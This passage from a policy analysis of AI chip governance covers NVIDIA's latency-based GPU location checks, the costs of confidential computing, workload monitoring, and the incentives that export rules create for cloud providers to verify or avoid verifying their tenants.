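PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, explains that NVIDIA estimates a GPU's location from how long messages take to travel between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a message, the GPU can be at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A reply from a GPU in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Because an operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, only a fast reply is good evidence of where the GPU is.

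That reasoning holds only if the reply must come from the GPU in question. If the GPU signs each reply with its own key, a machine in Malaysia can't answer for a GPU in China without forwarding the message there, which takes extra time. Without a signature, any nearby machine could answer, so the missing attestation on H100s is a problem for checking location as well as identity. PC Guide puts the accuracy at about that of looking up an internet address, which is usually enough to tell one country from another but not to distinguish between two neighbouring data centres.

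The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to support some form of location verification. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the bill in March, calling the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. NVIDIA's service shows that approximate location verification can run as software on existing chips, but it does not show how well the method resists an operator who wants to cheat.

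Even perfect identity and location checks would address only smuggling. Suppose 1,000 Blackwell GPUs sit in a Malaysian data centre, pass every daily check and reply within 5 milliseconds. If a company in Shanghai rents all of them, the operator has broken the November rule unless it has a licence, but none of these checks reveals the violation. The provider's customer records show who owns the tenant, but the agent doesn't collect them.

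The agent's other readings reveal more about how the GPUs are used, and include most of the nine measurements that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. NVIDIA may therefore be gathering much of what it would need to classify work on more than 100,000 GPUs, provided it stores readings often enough. But it has presented the service to regulators as a check on identity and location. The GPU's signature covers the firmware and configuration, and nothing in NVIDIA's description suggests that it covers the readings. An operator could alter the readings on the server before the agent sent them.

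Malaysia may ask for a measurement that is harder to alter. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures gives a rough check. If a site declares 10,000 GPUs but draws only enough electricity for 3,000, it has either left most of them idle or moved them, and an inspector would have reason to visit.

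## Market evidence: why providers adopt or avoid hardware enforcement

The November rule requires providers to identify their customers, but not to use confidential computing or signed usage readings. Providers adopt those only if they expect to earn money, avoid a loss or get more chips. Confidential computing protects the tenant's code, data and models, so the tenant has a reason to pay for it. Usage verification mainly helps regulators, chip suppliers and other governments. A tenant gains little from it, except when checking its own bill, and may prefer a provider that doesn't offer it.

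Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists extra charges for confidential processors, memory, disks and GPUs, but no charge for a signed record of what a tenant computed.

### The price of isolation

Google rents confidential H100s through flex-start, in which a job waits until machines are free. It charges $0.46 more per GPU-hour for a confidential H100 than for an ordinary one, or about $0.51 more with the charges for the machine's processors and memory. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists an ordinary H100 at $4.79 under the same scheme. Microsoft charges the same price for confidential and ordinary H100 machines in one of its regions, according to the price tracker CloudPrice's pages for the confidential *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* and the ordinary *Standard NC40ads H100 v5*.

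| Price per hour for one H100 | Ordinary | Confidential | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, flex-start | $4.79 | About $5.30 | 10.7% |
| Microsoft, East US 2 region | $6.98 | $6.98 | None |

CloudPrice recorded the two Microsoft prices about six months apart, and the machines differ slightly. The confidential one handles 30,000 uncached disk operations a second, compared with 100,000 for the other, and lacks accelerated networking.

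All these prices are for a whole GPU, which the tenant doesn't share with other tenants, so the surcharge mostly buys protection from the provider. The tenant also pays for the slowdown, because it rents by the hour. Researchers measured performance losses of 4–18% on single H100s. With those losses, the same work costs about 15–35% more in confidential mode at Google's prices and 4–22% more at Microsoft's.

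The limited range of products suggests that the market for isolation is small, though prices don't show how many customers choose it. Neither Google's nor Microsoft's confidential H100 machines would suit a frontier training run. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists confidential H100s only under flex-start or as spot machines, which Google can take back at short notice. At launch, Google sold them with one GPU per machine in three zones, according to its *From clicks to clusters*. Microsoft's *nccadsh100v5 series* describes a machine that also has one H100 and recommends it for tasks such as analytics and batch inference.

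S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for commodities, began covering US GPU rental in December 2026. It publishes 16 daily prices, separated by four GPU models and two types of service, but does not price confidential machines separately from ordinary ones. If providers were renting out a lot of confidential capacity at a known premium, a price-reporting company would have a reason to track it.

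### Break-even for 1,000 GPUs

NVIDIA's B300 rented for $7.19 per GPU-hour in late November 2026, according to an index by the start-up Liquid Compute in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that price, 1,000 GPUs cost

1,000 × 720 hours × $7.19 ≈ $5.18 million

for 30 days. Suppose confidential mode reduces inference throughput by 3% and makes training take 10–13% longer, about what Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s. The tenant then needs extra GPU-hours to finish the same work:

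| Workload | Extra GPU-hours per 30 days of work | Extra cost | Extra cost over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 3% loss of throughput | 22,300 | $160,000 | $1.9 million |
| Training, 10% longer | 72,000 | $518,000 | $6.3 million |
| Training, 13% longer | 93,600 | $673,000 | $8.2 million |

A provider that hosts a model and sells tokens bears this cost itself. It would have to raise its token price by 3.1% to break even, and a surcharge like Google's would be more than three times that. For training, a 10.7% surcharge would cover a 10% slowdown but not a 13% slowdown.

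A provider that rents by the hour is in a better position, because the tenant pays for the slowdown. A 10.7% surcharge on 1,000 B300s would bring in about $554,000 every 30 days, but the provider would also have to set up and maintain the confidential machines.

Someone also has to tune the software, or the overhead can be much higher. If 1,000 B300s served a small model with the 34–39% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on unmodified software, the extra GPU time would cost $2.7–3.3 million every 30 days. A large provider can spread the engineering work over many customers more easily than a small one. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a paper from a research mentoring programme, lists the trade-off between speed and security among the main limitations of workload certificates, because it gives companies a reason to choose weaker security.

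Whether a tenant should pay for isolation depends on how much it would lose if its model were stolen. Suppose a developer serves a model worth $1 billion on 1,000 GPUs. Isolation would cost $1.9 million a year and pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points. If the developer instead trained a frontier model of the same value on 60,000 B300s for 90 days, and isolation added 13% to the GPU-hours, the extra cost would be about $121 million. Isolation would then have to cut the risk of theft by 12 percentage points to pay for itself. The true cost could be higher, since the 13% comes from a single server.

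A government could also fine companies that go without isolation. If it had a 10% chance of catching a violation in a given year, the fine would have to exceed $82 million to outweigh the $8.2 million cost of slower training, or $19 million for inference.

These sums rise and fall with rents, which have been volatile. A B300 rented for $4.55 an hour a year earlier, so the same percentage slowdown cost 58% more by late November. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January. A provider with a queue of customers also has less need to attract them with extra security.

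### Regulated customers and valuable models

Customers in regulated industries may want someone other than the provider to confirm that their data are safe. DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, has worked with Google Cloud for a year on such a service. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments*, DigiCert will sign evidence that machines and workloads on Google Cloud are authentic and unaltered. An outside signature would be most useful where Google also makes the chip, as with its upcoming TPU 8tx, but the announcement doesn't mention TPUs. It also names no customers, and the claims about demand come from the two companies selling the service.

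Model developers are another potential market. Some customers insist on running a developer's model on machines they control, sometimes to keep it within their own country. The developer then has no technical way to enforce the contract. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for this problem from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. The weights are encrypted, and a separate server releases the key only after the customer's machine proves through attestation that it meets the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later.

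OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. The 91 tests in the public test suite, however, use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, so they confirm the software's logic but not the security of any machine. The standard also provides no way to distinguish a genuine hardware key from one an attacker has extracted.

OPAQUE also developed TRACE, an open standard that comes closer to usage verification. It produces a signed record of the software an AI agent ran, the policies in force, the kinds of data involved and the tools the agent used. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Microsoft support the standard and that the Linux Foundation will oversee it. The listed fields do not include the amount of computation, so a TRACE record could help a company in an audit but would not help a regulator calculate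 total FLOP.

TRACE's software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller. The promoters of these three projects offer no other adoption figure. The backing of large chipmakers shows that suppliers expect demand or hope to create it.

Ruiloba Portilla also sees a market among foreign customers, who could check a US provider's security without trusting its staff. Importers of US chips could also use the hardware to support their claims about what the chips are for.

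### Fraud and access to chips

Fraud detection is one use of monitoring that helps both provider and tenant. If a thief takes over a customer's account and mines cryptocurrency on 100 B300s for a weekend, the bill comes to about $35,000, which the customer will dispute and the provider may have to write off. A classifier that detected the change of workload within minutes could prevent most of the loss. The provider can do this without confidential computing or a signature that outsiders trust.

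Chip suppliers can demand more because providers cannot operate without chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that NVIDIA told cloud companies worldwide to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, though existing leases can continue. NVIDIA reportedly gave this instruction only verbally and has neither confirmed nor denied it. Southeast Asian companies that want to become official NVIDIA cloud partners must also use its Fleet Intelligence service.

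A provider that refused monitoring could lose far more than the monitoring would cost. At November's price, 1,000 B300s bring in about $63 million a year before expenses. This may explain why providers accept monitoring that their customers wouldn't pay for.

The reward for cheating is also large. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. If an operator had a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $22 million per rack to outweigh the $2.2 million gain. For an honest company with plans to expand, the threat of losing its chip supply may matter more than a fine.

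### When it pays not to look

A provider has a reason not to look for violations, because if it discovers one it may have to drop the customer or apply for a licence, and if it never looks it can keep the customer and later claim ignorance.

Until recently, US export law gave providers little reason to monitor rented computing. BIS placed it outside its rules in 2009 and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule covers some rentals, but only if the company involved has "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable.

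Such a standard can still reward providers for not investigating their customers. Suppose two data centre operators in Malaysia each rent 1,000 H100s to a local company that secretly belongs to a firm in Shanghai. The first operator traces the ownership and has to get a licence or give up the rental. The second accepts the company's paperwork, keeps the income and can argue that it had no reason for suspicion.

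BIS reduces this advantage by putting pressure on suppliers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a supplier must obtain the data centre's customer checks, including checks for indirect ownership, and be able to give them to BIS. Because BIS presumes knowledge when a data centre can't or won't answer, a careful supplier would not sell the second data centre any more chips. The presumption puts less pressure on a data centre that already has all the chips it wants. Jones Day notes that even when an export needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that renting to certain companies will require one, so the data centre can't easily claim it didn't know the rule.

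The presumption gives providers a reason to check who their customers are, but no reason to check what those customers compute. A workload classifier could increase a provider's legal risk. If it flags a tenant's declared inference as training, the provider has to decide whether the alarm makes a violation highly probable. Many alarms would be false, and each would take time to investigate. But if the provider ignored an alarm, it could later become evidence against the provider.

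Old usage records pose a similar risk. National Law Review reports that BIS now regards some rentals to Chinese companies as violations going back to 2023, so a provider that reconstructs its usage history for an auditor may be documenting its own past violations.

The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in 2024. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) explains that the rule would have required US cloud providers to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, whether or not they suspected misuse. Providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers. The department could have exempted providers that adopted good practices against misuse, which would have given them more reason to look for it.

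### Customers who can go elsewhere

Strict checks can drive customers away. Before the November rule, the Chinese AI company Moonshot held talks about renting at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware. The talks followed a White House statement that Moonshot had used such chips in Thailand. One source told CNBC about a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30–50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. It is unclear from the report whether this meant a higher price or only a larger advance payment, but either would let a provider protect itself financially without inspecting the tenant's work.

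The November rule made moving to Europe less useful, because it covers data centres everywhere outside the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover chips installed inside the United States, because they are not exports. A provider in Malaysia can therefore face a check that a US competitor does not, even for the same customer.

Providers' public comments have focused on demand. A Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, says Asian data centres are now trying to sell spare capacity to US buyers, and he links this to a 7% fall in B300 rents between the end of October and late November. Jain is building an exchange for computing capacity, so he has a commercial interest in this account, and rents could have fallen for other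 reasons.

Heim and colleagues expected this kind of movement and argue that oversight must be international to work. They also warn that extra checks could make it harder for US providers to sell to foreign governments, which may not want a US company to report on their computing.

### Providers with a stake in their tenants

Many AI developers have close ties to the companies that rent them chips. OpenAI has a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic has ties to Amazon and Google. According to Heim and colleagues, US and UK competition authorities were looking into such relationships by 2024. A provider that owns part of a developer benefits when the developer releases a successful model and loses money if a report to a regulator delays the release.

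A provider may also compete with its tenant. SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and should pay $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Google pays about $920 million a month.

SpaceX could therefore benefit from watching its tenants closely or from not watching them at all. Detailed readings could show SpaceX when Anthropic, a competitor, starts a large training run, how many chips the run uses and how long it takes. Confidential mode would hide the model and the data, but SpaceX could still estimate the run's size and timing from power and network traffic. Not watching could help SpaceX avoid having to report or suspend Anthropic, which would put the monthly payments at risk.

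A tenant's departure can be expensive for a provider even without a dispute. Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, though Sen does not connect this with monitoring. SpaceX is offering the chips to new tenants at around $5 per GPU-hour, so it would lose about $180 million in rent for every 30 days they all stand empty.
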